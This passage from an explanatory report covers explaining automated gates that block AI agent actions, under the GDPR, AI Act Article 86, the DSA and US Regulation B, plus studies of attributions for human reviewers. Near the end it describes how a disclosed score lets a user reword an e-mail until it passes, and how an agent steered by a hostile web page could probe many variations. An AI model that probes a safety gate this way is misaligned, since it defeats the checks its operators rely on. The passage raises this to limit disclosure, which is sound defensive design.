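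| The classifier gives higher scores to e-mails sent at night. | E-mails sent at night are more dangerous. |

The first sentence on the right singles out one of three facts that were all necessary. The analyst can use "because" when she can name the whole reason and show that it was sufficient. If she has a rule engine's trace or the decisions on all sixteen requests, she can write, "The gate blocked this e-mail because it would have sent a confidential file to an outsider without approval." She usually has no such proof for a classifier that reads the full text, so she should report which changes she made and what happened.

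The tense of an explanation also matters. "The score fell when we added an approval" describes a run that took place, but "Your e-mail will go through with an approval" is a prediction that could turn out wrong if the company updates the classifier that afternoon.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Some gates decide about people, for example by refusing a loan or closing an account. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful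 information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

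The judges held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used. The judges added that an Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

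An approximate attribution does little to meet this test. A bare list of SHAP values is hardly easier to understand than a formula, and LIME's default explanation of the blocked e-mail, which puts the managed device first, would mislead anyone who wanted to contest the decision. An attribution computed on the wrong model is worse, because the firm also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it disclosed. The operator of the zero-trust gate for AWS would have to do the same if she handed over SHAP values from a separate classifier. Rerunning the gate with changed data comes much closer to what the judges described. The operator should still list the data that the gate used, because a few changes that alter the decision may not reveal all of it.

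A company that only supplies scores may have the same duties. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the judges treated a score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If a bank blocks every applicant above a vendor's suggested threshold, the vendor may also have to explain the decision.

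The GDPR could still change. The European Commission proposed two "omnibus" laws in November 2025, one on AI and one on data. In its April briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the data proposal to follow a standard negotiation timetable and the AI proposal to move faster. The AI law passed in July. It amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

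### Article 86 of the AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human relied on an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in its second point. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company using the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

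A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, kept that as the general date and did not amend Article 86. But it postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. The postponed requirements include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk.

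The Commission discussed this problem in a presentation to the Council of the European Union on the original proposal. It explained that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, though duties outside the postponed sections, such as Article 86, "may already apply". The most natural reading is that Article 86 has been in force since August 2026 but covers almost no systems until December 2027. Although Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, it also requires the system to be high-risk, and that classification comes from Article 6.

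Under the European Union's amended transition rule, the Act applies to companies using high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules took effect only if the design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are redesigned. A hiring gate that a private company bought in 2026 and never redesigned may therefore remain outside Article 86.

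AlgoSoc, a research programme, published an analysis arguing that the right's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR's right overshadows it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not define "main elements". An attribution could help an analyst choose them, but she would need to remove irrelevant facts such as M. The attribution also doesn't show the system's role in the decision. If a human made the final decision, the company has to explain whether she saw the score and could overrule it, and what threshold applied.

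### Content moderation and credit refusals

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks and online marketplaces, to give a user a statement of reasons if they remove her post or suspend her account because they consider her content illegal or against their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, why the content conflicts with it, and how to seek redress. This duty has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024, and the AI Omnibus did not amend it.

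An attribution can show which words raised a moderation score, but not which policy clause they break or why. A language-model judge that cites a clause is better suited to explaining this, provided the service tests the citation.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. For a scoring system, the official commentary accepts as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

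For a score that adds up points, these methods give SHAP values with two different backgrounds, and they can produce different notices:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 32 |

Compared with all applicants, income is 20 points short and payment history 15, so income comes first. The order reverses when the comparison is with applicants near the pass mark, because income is then 5 points short and payment history 12. American credit law is therefore the most favourable of the four to attributions. But the commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, so a lender would take a legal risk by explaining a separate model built to imitate its own.

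Most blocked agent actions fall outside all four laws. Stopping an agent from deleting a folder or e-mailing a file usually doesn't have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, moderate content on a hosting service or refuse anyone credit. An employee whose e-mail was blocked probably has no legal right to know why. That could change if her employer automatically dismissed her based on how many of her e-mails were blocked. She may also be able to request a copy of her personal data in the gate's log, because the GDPR's general right of access doesn't depend on an automated decision.

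### Whether attributions help human reviewers

When a gate escalates doubtful cases to a person, an operator might attach an attribution, hoping the reviewer will catch more wrong flags. The experimental evidence that this helps is weak. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three popular explanation methods on online fraud detection, under conditions close to real use, and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

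They were revising an experiment from *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021). In it, fraud analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, with the data and the model's score, and with the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation as well recovered only part of that loss.

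*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that, across three datasets, explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The experiment closest to a policy-gate setting is in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), where 159 participants judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct. SHAP explanations made no significant difference to their performance, though that doesn't prove the explanations had no effect. None of these experiments involved actions by AI agents.

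An operator can run her own trial by mixing flags that she knows to be wrong into the review queue and showing attributions to half of the reviewers, chosen at random. She should count wrong and correct flags separately. Suppose each group reviews the same 200 flagged e-mails, of which 40 are harmless:

| | Without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless e-mails released | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
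| Dangerous e-mails kept blocked | 144 of 160 | 154 of 160 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 86% |

Accuracy rose, but the reviewers caught fewer wrong flags. They may have agreed with the gate more often, which raises accuracy when most flags are correct. A third group could be given attributions from other e-mails. If those reviewers are just as accurate, the improvement doesn't come from the content of the explanations.

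### How much detail each reader should get

A detailed reason also helps people get past the gate. A sender who learns that her e-mail scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 can reword it a little at a time, checking the score, until the e-mail passes. A list of the words that raised the score would save her most of that work. If she sees only the verdict, she has to guess which edits lower the score.

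The operator can choose how much detail each reader sees, much as EXTree lets an operator hide attributes. The employee sees facts about her own e-mail and which changes the policy permits. The operator sees scores, thresholds and word lists, and the auditor sees the full record. The agent should get no more than the employee, because a hostile web page may be steering it and it can try many variations in a minute.

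The operator may leave things out of a message, but she shouldn't replace the real reason with a more convenient one. "A security check stopped this e-mail, and we can't give the details" is incomplete but true. If the real reason was a secret fraud signal, "Your attachment is too large" would lead the employee to compress a file needlessly, and it would put a false statement in the audit record.

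Where the GDPR gives someone a right to an explanation, the operator can't decide alone what to withhold as a trade secret. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would expose a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such a blanket exclusion.
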